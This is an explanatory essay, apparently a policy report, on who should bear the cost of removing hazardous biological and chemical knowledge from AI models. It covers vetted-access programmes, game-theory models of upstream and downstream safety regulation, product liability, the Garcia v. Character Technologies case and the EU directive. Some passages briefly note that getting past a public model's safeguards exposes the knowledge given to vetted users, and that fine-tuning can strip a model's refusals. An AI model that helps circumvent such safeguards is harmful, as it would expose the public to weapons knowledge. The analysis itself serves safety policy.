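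Developers sometimes waive the price of the model as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced vetted access for companies and government partners that build defences against biological threats. OpenAI covers the cost of access, including for work on vaccines and diagnostics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. In August, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it would offer up to $50,000 in credits per research project. At the time, biologists and chemists could spend the credits only on Opus-class models, so a grant didn't help much if their main obstacle was permission to use other models.

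Small laboratories probably do worst. Vetting costs a developer roughly the same whether the applicant is a drug company or a two-person laboratory. If it costs $100,000 per applicant, as in the example, a laboratory that would gain $20,000 isn't worth admitting, however honest its staff. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one poster complains that researchers in small university labs can't get the necessary business accounts for administrative or financial reasons. A few posts don't show how common this is, but with these vetting costs it would probably happen even if everyone acted reasonably. Cheaper vetting would help, perhaps by having universities or public funders vouch for many laboratories at once.

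The developer may also have its own interest in who gets access. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and says the company has started its own drug discovery work. A company in that position decides which potential competitors may use its best biology model. It may decide fairly, but an outside body should probably hear appeals.

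Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, someone who gets past Fable's safeguards can reach the knowledge that Mythos offers to vetted users. A filtered public model with a separately trained version for biologists would avoid that problem, but it would require building, testing and hosting two models. Neither arrangement works once the unfiltered weights can be downloaded.

### Who should end up paying

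A government could get developers to filter out hazardous knowledge by ordering them to, by charging those that don't, or by paying those that do. So even if the upstream developer is clearly the cheapest avoider, that alone doesn't show that it should pay for the filtering out of its profits. Calabresi and Melamed point out that, in general, a state can give people a right and then pay them to limit its use, or make them buy the right in the first place. The choice depends partly on whom the state wants to be richer.

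A developer paid according to how much hazardous text it removed would have a reason to collect more of it. Coase noted a similar incentive in his example of the rancher, who might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment from the farmer, though Coase thought this wouldn't change the long-run outcome. Payments also make building risky models more profitable, while charges make it less profitable. These are good reasons to bill the developer first. It can then recover some of the cost through its prices.

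Filtering benefits nearly everyone, because nearly everyone is a potential victim, and this may be a reason for taxpayers to fund it. The argument is much better for things that many developers can share, such as expert definitions of dangerous biology and secret test questions, because one developer that paid for these would be subsidising its competitors. It isn't persuasive for the filter itself. We don't normally pay a factory to keep poison out of the river, even though the whole town benefits, because the owner had no right to put it there.

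A developer should also consider how much each licensee benefits when it recovers its costs. If it charges each of 100 licensees $20,000, a clinical-notes firm with ten staff pays as much as a drug company. A charge based on usage or revenue would be fairer and less likely to drive small firms out of the market. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation often burdens small firms disproportionately, and a flat fee passed on by a supplier could do the same.

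Coleman's objection is more fundamental. He once analysed accidents in terms of costs himself, but came to think that this misses what matters morally, which is that people owe one another a duty of care. Someone who hurts another person by failing in that duty has wronged them and should repair the harm. On this view, a developer that knowingly skips a cheap and effective filter owes something to the people its model helps to injure. So does a firm that strips out a model's safeguards, even if the developer could have prevented the harm more cheaply. A rule that made only the cheapest avoider pay would let some wrongdoers off, because the wrongdoer can be a different firm. How courts should divide the damages is a separate question.

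But a duty to repair does little for the victims of a catastrophe if the firm responsible can't pay. Coleman describes an alternative from Calabresi's book, a pool in which everyone who takes the same unjustified risk contributes the same amount, whether or not they hurt anyone. Coleman doubts that this would be practical for careless driving, because the police would have to watch every intersection. It looks more practical for upstream developers of foundation models, because a regulator could plausibly inspect the few companies that train the most capable models and charge any that hadn't taken reasonable precautions. Inspecting thousands of downstream firms would be much harder, for the same reason that watching every driver would be.

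Some legitimate users lose something even when every firm behaves well. Calabresi worried about a similar group, the victims of accidents that weren't worth preventing. They suffer under a policy that benefits society as a whole, and he thought others should share their losses, for instance through insurance. Biologists were in a comparable position when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic says that refining its safeguards first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, so programmers and office workers got it sooner because biologists couldn't use it for their work. The company and its other customers gained from that decision, so it would be fair for them to pay for vetting the biologists, including those at laboratories too small to be commercially worth admitting.

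## How one firm responds when a safety rule binds another

Comparing costs can show which firm would remove hazardous knowledge most cheaply, but only on the assumption that each firm's effort stays the same whatever the law requires of the others. An upstream developer that knows its customers must meet a safety standard may do less itself and leave the rest to them.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to work out when this would happen. The paper was first posted in March 2025, and the final version appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026. Laufer gives an analogy in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of large suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks,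 expecting the restaurants to catch any bad food.

### Two firms that share revenue

The game has an upstream firm, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a downstream firm, which adapts it for one market. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both of them. The upstream firm then chooses how much safety to add. The downstream firm sees this and adds its own, and the two share the product's revenue in fixed proportions. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

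In the full game, the firms also choose how well the product performs, but the main result holds even when safety is their only choice. Safety is a single number, the sum of what the two firms add. The published version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, counts as safety investment anything the firms spend to make harm less likely or less severe, including harm from misuse. Buyers pay more for a safer product. Costs are quadratic, so a firm that doubles its contribution spends four times as much.

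The simplest example sets revenue equal to total safety, sets both firms' cost coefficients to 1 and gives each firm half the revenue. If the upstream firm adds u and the downstream firm adds d, then

upstream profit = 0.5(u + d) − u²

downstream profit = 0.5(u + d) − d²

Without regulation, extra safety earns each firm 0.5 per unit. Adding more costs a firm 2u per unit once it has added u, so each firm stops at u = 0.25. Total safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

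### A floor just below what the firms already do

Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the firms already reach. If the upstream firm keeps investing as before, it earns 0.1875. If it invests nothing, the downstream firm has to supply all 0.49 or give up the product. Supplying it costs 0.49² = 0.2401, and half the revenue is 0.245, so the downstream firm still makes 0.0049 and stays in business. The upstream firm stops investing because it then collects 0.245 at no cost. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the downstream firm loses 97% of its profit.

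Some lower floors reduce safety more. The upstream firm prefers to add nothing whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A floor of 0.38 cuts it by almost a quarter. With a floor below 0.375, the upstream firm would lose more revenue by adding nothing than it saved in costs, so both firms act as if the rule didn't exist. Laufer and colleagues call such a fall in safety backfiring, and prove that some floor will cause it in every game with quadratic costs where both firms share the revenue.

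Their formulas also give the results for stricter floors and for floors on the upstream firm.

| Rule | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Total safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream floor of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| Downstream floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Downstream floor of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
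| Upstream floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict downstream rule makes the product safer. With a floor of 1, the downstream firm would lose money if it had to provide all the required safety itself, so the upstream firm adds 0.29, just enough to keep its customer from quitting. Safety doubles, but the downstream firm's profit disappears, and the upstream firm earns more than twice what it did without regulation. If the floor is above 2, at least one firm would lose money, so nobody makes the product.

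*Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) reports the result, but its headline is broader than the proof. In the example, three quarters of the floors below 0.50 have no effect. The harmful range also depends on how the firms divide the revenue. Safety would fall only for floors between 0.45 and 0.50 if the upstream firm got 20% of the revenue, but the range would start at about 0.30 if it got 80%. An upstream firm with a larger share gains more from the revenue that its customer's work brings in.

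The firms cannot always fix the problem by renegotiating their shares. In the first version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate once they know the floor, and assume they pick the shares that maximize joint profit. With a floor of 0.49, the upstream firm then takes about 88% of the revenue and each firm adds 0.245. They share the work again, but total safety is still 0.49, and the downstream firm makes no profit. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games under three theories of how firms bargain and found some backfiring under each.

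### Why firms might want a rule

The last row of the table is better for everyone than the first. Each unit of extra safety brings the two firms a combined revenue of 1, so their joint profit is highest when each adds 0.5 units. Left alone, each firm adds only 0.25 because it pays the full cost of its own contribution but gets half of the revenue.

The two firms could each promise to add 0.5, but the downstream firm moves last. Once the upstream firm has added its 0.5, the downstream firm earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise and 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. The upstream firm anticipates that this would leave it with a profit of 0.125, so it never adds the 0.5. A law that sets floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream makes both promises believable, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of rule a commitment device.

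An upstream floor alone raises safety only to 0.75, and the upstream firm does the extra work while the downstream firm gets most of the benefit. A downstream floor alone can raise safety to 1, but it wipes out the downstream firm's profit and brings the two firms' total spending to 0.59, compared with 0.50 when they divide the work evenly.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, though an established company might also welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford. The regulator also has to know the firms' costs and revenues well enough to choose floors that help. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the game doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The evidence for backfiring is a proof and simulations, and *The backfiring effect of weak AI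 safety regulation* calls for observations of what real rules do.

### A market with competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain and finds no backfiring. In it, one upstream firm sells access to a language model to several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The upstream firm first decides how much to invest in safety. Each downstream firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety work to do itself and chooses how much to sell.

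Only the agencies lose reputation or pay fines when a chatbot gets something wrong. The upstream firm still has a reason to care about safety, because a safer model saves its customers money and the firm can charge them more for it.

Safety in this market comes from training examples that teach the model to avoid errors. The first examples help a great deal and later ones help less:

accident cost per sale = b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

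Here k is the amount of safety data a downstream firm collects, and n is the amount the upstream firm collects. The number b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly data reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the upstream firm's general examples help each downstream firm less than its own examples do.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate Tsoy's formulas. Ten downstream firms each pay the upstream firm a flat subscription. Data costs 1 per unit whoever collects it, and the upstream firm can bargain for half of each customer's gain. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units of upstream data are worth 5 units of a customer's own. Each customer has a target beyond which more data would cost more than it saves. If the target is 20, the customer subtracts the value of the upstream data and collects the rest itself.

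Collecting n units upstream therefore saves each of the ten customers √n units:

gain to the whole industry = 10√n − n, which is highest at n = 25

gain to the upstream firm = 5√n − n, which is highest at n = 6.25

The upstream firm stops at 6.25. Going on to 25 would cost it 18.75 and save its customers 25, but the firm would receive only 12.5 of that saving. The customers would be better off if they jointly paid the firm to do more, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

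In this example the upstream firm's low effort makes the industry spend 6.25 more than it needs to, but it doesn't make the final products less safe. Each customer collects 17.5 units instead of 15, so every product still reaches the target of 20. Low upstream effort would reduce final safety only if the upstream firm's data alone took customers past their target, so that none of them collected any more.

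Competition also affects the customers' own effort. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, who then invest more. If the ten firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, their target is twice the level that would maximise the industry's profit. Industry profit leaves out harm to everyone else, so this target isn't necessarily too high for the public.

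A downstream floor can't reduce safety in this market. A floor of 15 changes nothing, since customers already reach 20. With a floor of 30, each customer collects another ten units, while the upstream firm stays at 6.25. The upstream firm still bears some of the cost, because access to the model is now worth less to its customers and they negotiate lower fees. It absorbs half of their net loss. If the floor is too strict, some customers may stop using the model.

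### Why the two games disagree

Tsoy attributes backfiring to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' game and to the fact that the game doesn't directly model competition and bargaining. How the upstream firm gets paid seems to matter most. In the original example, it receives half the revenue however much of the safety it supplied, so once a floor fixes the final safety level, doing more of the work itself earns it nothing extra. In Tsoy's market, the upstream firm negotiates its fee after doing the work, so customers pay it something for every unit of safety they no longer have to supply themselves.

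One way to check this is to change only the payment, keeping the two firms and the quadratic costs. The downstream firm now keeps all the revenue and pays a flat fee, negotiated after the upstream firm has contributed, that splits the remaining gain equally. Without regulation, the downstream firm adds 0.5, because it keeps everything that extra safety earns, and the upstream firm adds 0.25. Together they reach 0.75, so downstream floors up to that level change nothing. Above that, the upstream firm adds a third of the floor, so a floor of 0.9 raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.30. The floor no longer backfires, even though this version has no competition and no safety data.

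Real contracts are closer to Tsoy's market when a large customer negotiates a new price for each new model, and closer to the original game when the developer takes a fixed percentage of a product's sales. But a customer will pay extra for a safer model only if it can tell that the model is safer. A travel agency can count complaints about bad advice, but it has no comparable way to find out how much dangerous virology knowledge a model contains.

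Tsoy also finds that if the law moved part of the existing accident costs from the downstream firms to the upstream firm, the upstream firm would raise its fees to match, leaving investment and profits unchanged. Adding new costs could increase investment, but it would also make the whole business less profitable, which would tend to reduce investment.

### The case for subsidies

A regulator that wants more safety in Tsoy's market could raise the fines for accidents. Higher fines would raise each customer's target but not the upstream firm's effort, at least while customers are topping up its data. With β at 1, a fourfold increase in the cost of accidents would double the target to 40 and leave the upstream firm's effort at 6.25. The customers would do all the extra work, even where the upstream firm could do some of it more cheaply.

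The regulator could instead require the upstream firm to collect 25 units. The industry as a whole would gain, but the upstream firm would spend 18.75 more and recover only 12.5 through fees.

A subsidy gets the same result without that loss. If the government paid half the cost of upstream safety data, the upstream firm would choose 25 units on its own. The subsidy would cost about 12. The government could raise this by taxing the firms involved, and together they would still be about 6 better off, because they would no longer pay ten times for work that one firm can do once. Tsoy proposes this kind of tax to cover part of the cost.

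Halving the customers' data costs instead would raise the target from 20 to about 28, making the products safer. But customers who can collect data cheaply won't pay as much for someone else's, so the upstream firm would cut its own effort from 6.25 units to about 1.6. While customers are still adding data, a downstream subsidy increases safety, whereas an upstream subsidy makes the same level of safety cheaper. Once the upstream firm's data covers the target, only an upstream subsidy increases safety further.

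An upstream subsidy suits hazardous knowledge better, because paying a customer cannot remove a document from the original pretraining data. Tsoy's reasoning also applies best when work helps many firms but whoever does it gets only part of the benefit. That is another reason to spend public money on shared definitions and test questions rather than on each developer's own filter.

### When buyers pay nothing for removal

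Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. His formula describes frequent, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer as firms collect more data, and a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon isn't that kind of error. The firms in both games also gain something from a safer product, but buyers have little reason to pay for the removal of hazardous knowledge, because most of the victims would be strangers.

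Suppose the product in the original example earns 1 regardless of its safety, and the firms still split the revenue evenly and face the same costs. Without regulation, neither firm adds any safety and each earns 0.5. With a downstream floor of 0.5, the upstream firm still adds nothing, and the downstream firm supplies the full 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, which halves its profit.

Safety has still risen from 0 to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues note in their 2025 revision that a rule can't backfire when firms wouldn't invest in safety without it, because there is no safety to lose. If safety earned a tenth of what it did in the original example, unregulated safety would be 0.05, and a downstream rule could reduce it by at most that much. Backfiring in the strict sense is therefore probably a minor worry for hazardous knowledge.

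The upstream firm can still leave the work to its customer, which makes removal more expensive. If each firm had added 0.25, the total cost would have been 0.125 instead of 0.25. Floors on both firms would split the work this way, but neither firm would welcome them, because each would earn 0.4375, less than the 0.5 it made with no rule. The rule worked as a commitment device only because buyers paid for safety. When the benefit goes to people other than the buyers, a government can't count on the industry to ask for the rule.

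Tsoy's formulas give a more hopeful answer, though this use of them goes beyond what he intended. If accidents cost the downstream firms nothing, nobody collects safety data. A downstream floor of 20 then gives those firms a reason to pay for upstream help, and the upstream firm collects up to 6.25 units. The downstream rule creates demand for upstream work here, whereas in the original game it gives the upstream firm a reason to help only if its customer would otherwise quit.

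Without outside testing, the original game probably describes hazardous knowledge more accurately, because customers can't tell which model is worth paying more for. If a trusted evaluator tested base models and published the results, customers with a safety duty to meet could look for a supplier that had already removed most of the hazardous knowledge, and developers could charge for it.

OpenAI and Moonshot have both already filtered some hazardous material from their training data. Whether a weak downstream rule would make a developer stop depends on why it filters. If it fears being publicly linked to a disaster, a duty on its customers doesn't remove that fear. If it filters mainly to reassure customers, it might well decide that their own compliance tests are enough reassurance.

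### Work that only one firm can do

Both games add up the firms' contributions as if one firm's could replace the other's. This is roughly right for programs that block dangerous answers, which a developer or its customer can run, but wrong for filtering pretraining data.

Removal may be much harder downstream. If, in the example where buyers pay nothing for safety, the same amount of safety costs the downstream firm 25 times as much, that firm can add only about 0.14 before it makes a loss. To meet a floor of 0.5, the upstream firm has to add the other 0.36 or lose its customer. It adds the 0.36 because it still earns 0.37 after doing so. A rule on the downstream firm then works much like a rule on the upstream firm.

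A safety test for the customer puts pressure on the developer to remove hazardous knowledge only if the test is demanding. If the customer can pass by buying a cheap blocking program, the developer is under no pressure and leaves the knowledge in the model. Leaving the work to others would do the most harm when the downstream test is lenient, because both firms would comply without removing anything.

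Laufer and colleagues simulated a game in which firms can invest in both safety and performance, including several cases where making a product safer also made performance cheaper or more expensive to improve. When only the downstream firm had to meet a minimum safety level, the upstream firm consistently invested in performance alone. For hazardous knowledge, the risk is that base models would become more capable with no more filtering than before.

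The game also does not allow the downstream firm to make a product less safe than the model it started with, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. An upstream floor is therefore less dependable than it appears in the table, especially if the developer meets it with refusal training rather than filtering.

This supports placing duties on both firms, but the duties should differ according to what each firm controls. Laufer and colleagues' game measures both firms on the same scale, which simplifies the algebra but would work poorly in a rule. A clinical-notes firm could score very well by accepting only recordings of appointments, while the developer kept selling the same unfiltered model to everyone else.

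## Product liability and the division of damages

A regulator can give each firm duties that match what it controls, while a court steps in after someone has been hurt and has to decide how much each responsible firm owes. Victims can sue for negligence, which means showing that a firm was careless, or under strict product liability, which means showing that it sold a product with a defect that caused the harm. For hazardous knowledge, lawyers have to reason from cases about fertiliser, mushrooms and car seats, and from one well-known case about a chatbot.

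### What would make a model defective

A product can be defective because one copy was made wrong, because it lacked a warning, or because every copy shares a bad design. Hazardous knowledge is mainly a design problem. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability is a summary of American law that many state courts consult. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

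For a foundation model, the obvious alternative design is the same model trained on filtered data. A victim's expert could cite the low cost of filtering reported in *Deep Ignorance*, and the developer would reply that the models in that study were small. On present evidence, the victim would have a decent argument about biology and a poor one about hacking.

The alternative-design test is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Some states instead ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which could be harsher on developers, since few people expect a chemistry assistant to explain how to poison a crowd. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor who opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts consider the injury before them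 but not the wider benefits, and so may discourage systems that do more good than harm. His point applies well to biology, because no one sues over a vaccine that arrives late. Under the alternative-design test, the developer can at least present such losses to the jury.

A developer could also deny that knowledge is a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopaedia and poisoned themselves. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. However, other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them more like instruments than books. A model that helps a user correct a failed experiment seems closer to the chart than to the book.

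### The model as a component

Under section 5 of the Restatement, a company that supplies a component for another firm's product is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. For example, a company that makes a cracked valve is liable if the crack makes a boiler burst. If the valve is sound but wrong for that boiler, the company is liable only if it substantially participated in designing the valve into the boiler.

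In a variation on the earlier example, Firm A licenses an unfiltered model to Firm B, which builds a chemistry assistant and sells it online to anyone with a credit card. A customer uses it to poison people. The victims would argue that the model was defective when it left A. A would argue that it supplied a sound general-purpose component, which would have been safe in a hospital with proper access controls, and that B created the danger by selling to everybody.

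The victims' argument looks stronger if A licensed the model for general use, since B's customers were then the sort of people A should have expected, and weaker if A sold it only for use by vetted laboratories. Access through an ordinary interface probably doesn't count as substantial participation, but a joint project in which A's engineers tune the model and design the product with B might. This gives A an incentive not to help B with the design, even with its safety, because the more A helps, the easier it is to call A a participant.

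A has a further defence if B knew what it was buying. Under the Restatement's commentary, a supplier generally has no duty to warn a sophisticated buyer that a sound component is unsuitable for the buyer's particular purpose. A related rule covers suppliers of hazardous materials. In Webb v. Special Electric, a 2016 asbestos case, California's highest court held that a supplier can rely on a buyer to pass on warnings if the buyer knows, or has reason to know, of the specific danger and the supplier's reliance is reasonable.

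Most buyers of foundation models don't know the specific danger, because they can't search the training data or run the developer's private tests. The defence would work best for vetted-access programmes, in which a laboratory asks for a less restricted model and the developer tells it what the restrictions blocked. Even then, a warning doesn't protect strangers from a reader who intends to poison them. The defence also concerns only warnings, so it wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim that A should have filtered the data.

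A supplier can often escape liability if someone substantially modified the product after the sale and the modification caused the harm, especially if the supplier could not have foreseen it. A would therefore have a good defence if B deliberately trained away the model's refusals, but a much weaker one if the refusals wore off when B fine-tuned the model on harmless laboratory records. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can have this effect, so A could have foreseen it.

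### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character Technologies' app, Character A.I., mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The victim was the user himself, and his mother complained about chatbots that behaved like people and an app that let children use them, rather than about weapons knowledge. The case matters here because she also sued Google, which was further up the supply chain.

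According to her complaint, the founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 to start Character Technologies. The complaint alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google contributed intellectual property to the design. From 2023 Google also supplied the cloud computing. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired the founders.

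Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (21 May 2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida still allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

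The court applied the two situations in section 5. If Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to this app. On participation, the court relied on Google's chips and cloud services, without which, according to the complaint, the app "wouldn't be a product". The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a maker of car seats had designed them with Saturn, the car company, but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

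The reasoning about cloud services is the least convincing part. A company that rents out chips doesn't usually decide how a chatbot talks to children, and the seat maker seems to have been more involved with the car than such a company is with the chatbot. If renting out computing power counted as integration, hosts could be liable for products they didn't help design.

The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge of it. She pointed to internal reports in which Google employees described the dangers of its models. A developer that tests its model for weapons knowledge creates similar documents. Those documents would show that the developer knew about the danger, though not necessarily that it knew a particular customer was selling a defective product. A rule that punished developers for having such documents would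 give them a reason not to run the tests.

The order's treatment of products would matter even more in a weapons case. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that the court treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check counts as a defect, but a correct answer about growing a virus looks like an idea, so a victim would have to sue over the choices that let it through, such as the decision not to filter or the decision to sell without checks. Goldman criticizes the order in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calling the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

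Goldman also worries that any company offering a model for others to build on could become strictly liable for whatever they build, and might respond by selling only its own finished products. This reads Garcia too broadly, because the complaint there alleged an unusually close relationship between the supplier and its customer. His worry is more plausible for hazardous knowledge, because if a court held that an unfiltered model was itself defective, the supplier would be liable even if it had no part in designing the customer's product.

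The allegations never went to trial. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal, and a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that the parties had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. The filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case.

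So no jury decided whether Google had supplied part of the app, whether the app was defective, whether a defect caused the death, or what percentage of the damages each company should pay. The court also left open whether a chatbot's output is speech that the US Constitution protects. The order is one trial judge's ruling on an early motion, so it doesn't bind other courts. Later suits against Google and OpenAI may provide more guidance. In February 2026 a California court grouped several of them under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

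### Dividing $100 million

If a jury did reach the question of shares, it might award the poisoning victims $100 million and assign 60% of the responsibility to A, for selling the unfiltered model, and 40% to B, for selling to anyone without checks. These percentages, called comparative shares, divide the damages between the firms, but a separate rule determines how much the victims can collect from each.

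Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $100 million from either firm. If they collect it all from A, A can then demand that B pay its $40 million share, which is called contribution. Under several liability, each firm owes the victims only its own share. Some states mix the two. In California, defendants in negligence cases are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and grief.

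If both firms are solvent, A ends up paying $60 million and B $40 million under any of these rules. The results differ if B is bankrupt. The table assumes that B's estate pays its creditors 10 cents on the dollar and, for the mixed rule, that $70 million of the award is for economic losses. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Victims receive | A ends up paying | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
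| Both solvent, any rule | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B bankrupt, joint and several | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| B bankrupt, several only | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| B bankrupt, mixed rule | 89.2 | 85.2 | 4 |

The liability rule determines who bears the $36 million that B fails to pay. A bears all of it under joint and several liability, and the victims bear all of it under several liability. Under the mixed rule, A bears $25.2 million and the victims bear $10.8 million.

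Joint liability seems preferable when the victims never dealt with either firm, because A chose to do business with B and could have checked B's finances. A might still fairly complain that it is paying for B's wrongdoing, and joint liability becomes harder to defend as A's share shrinks. If a jury assigned A 5% of the responsibility for $100 million in damages, A could owe the full $100 million instead of $5 million. Some states therefore reserve joint liability for defendants whose share is above a set level.

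Joint liability also affects who can get a licence. If A has to cover its customers' unpaid damages, it will prefer customers with money or insurance, and a ten-person firm may have neither. If A fails instead, and B is that ten-person firm, joint liability would bankrupt B too. In practice, the rule tends to make the larger firm pay, whatever percentages the jury chose, and the larger firm is usually upstream.

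### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle with Garcia. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which drew its financial figures from the news site 404 Media, reports that the company was losing about $8–9 million a month in August. The company had begun by building its own model but later saved money by training existing open-weight models further, which made it a downstream developer like B.

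Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, the brand and the models with a bid of over $32 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the court approves both sales, they will bring in about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company owes.

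The estate may have much less than that to distribute. If losses had continued at the August rate from the filing until the planned closing on 31 December, they would have consumed another $21–24 million. Bankruptcy lawyers and secured lenders generally get paid before people with injury claims. In a case like this, a guess of 10 cents on the dollar would not be absurd.

Victims also cannot simply pursue the business under its new owner. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer's November contract, at an earlier price of $10 million, also required a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for users' interactions with the chatbots before the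 sale. The court had scheduled its hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

If Garcia had refused to settle and won at trial after the bankruptcy, Google would have owed only the percentage of damages the jury assigned to it, if any, because Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence and product claims in 2006. She would have had to wait with the other creditors for the rest. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not against its co-defendants, which gives a victim's lawyer another reason to sue upstream companies too.

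### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly states that software is a product, which had been in doubt. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a model already on sale before then falls under the older rules.

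Member states must put the directive into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, because directives bind governments. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation to people who lose out. A victim therefore needs to check her own country's statute first.

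Under the directive, A would be liable as the maker of a defective component, and B as the manufacturer of the finished assistant. A can avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in B's design or in instructions B gave it, but B is liable to the victim even when the fault lies in a part it bought. Both firms are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs how one recovers money from the other.

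A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part its modification did not affect. A firm that only replaced a car's seats can easily prove this about the brakes, but fine-tuning may have slightly changed every parameter in a model, and no separate part contains the virology. A court would probably have to compare what the model could do before and after the changes, so a downstream firm would be wise to keep a copy of the original model and its test results.

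The directive's special protection for small software companies fits this supply chain badly. The directive lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to recover its losses from a micro or small firm that supplied defective software. This helps a small company that sells a component to a large one, but with foundation models the large company is usually the supplier. The clinical-notes firm would benefit only if it sold its tool as a component to, say, a large maker of hospital software.

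A more basic problem is that the directive may not cover harm from hazardous knowledge. Its introductory text says that information is not a product and that liability should not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. A developer would surely quote this in its defence. The victims would reply that their complaint is about the software that produced the dangerous answer and about its missing safeguards. European courts will face much the same question as the judge in Garcia.

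### The poisoner's part in the harm

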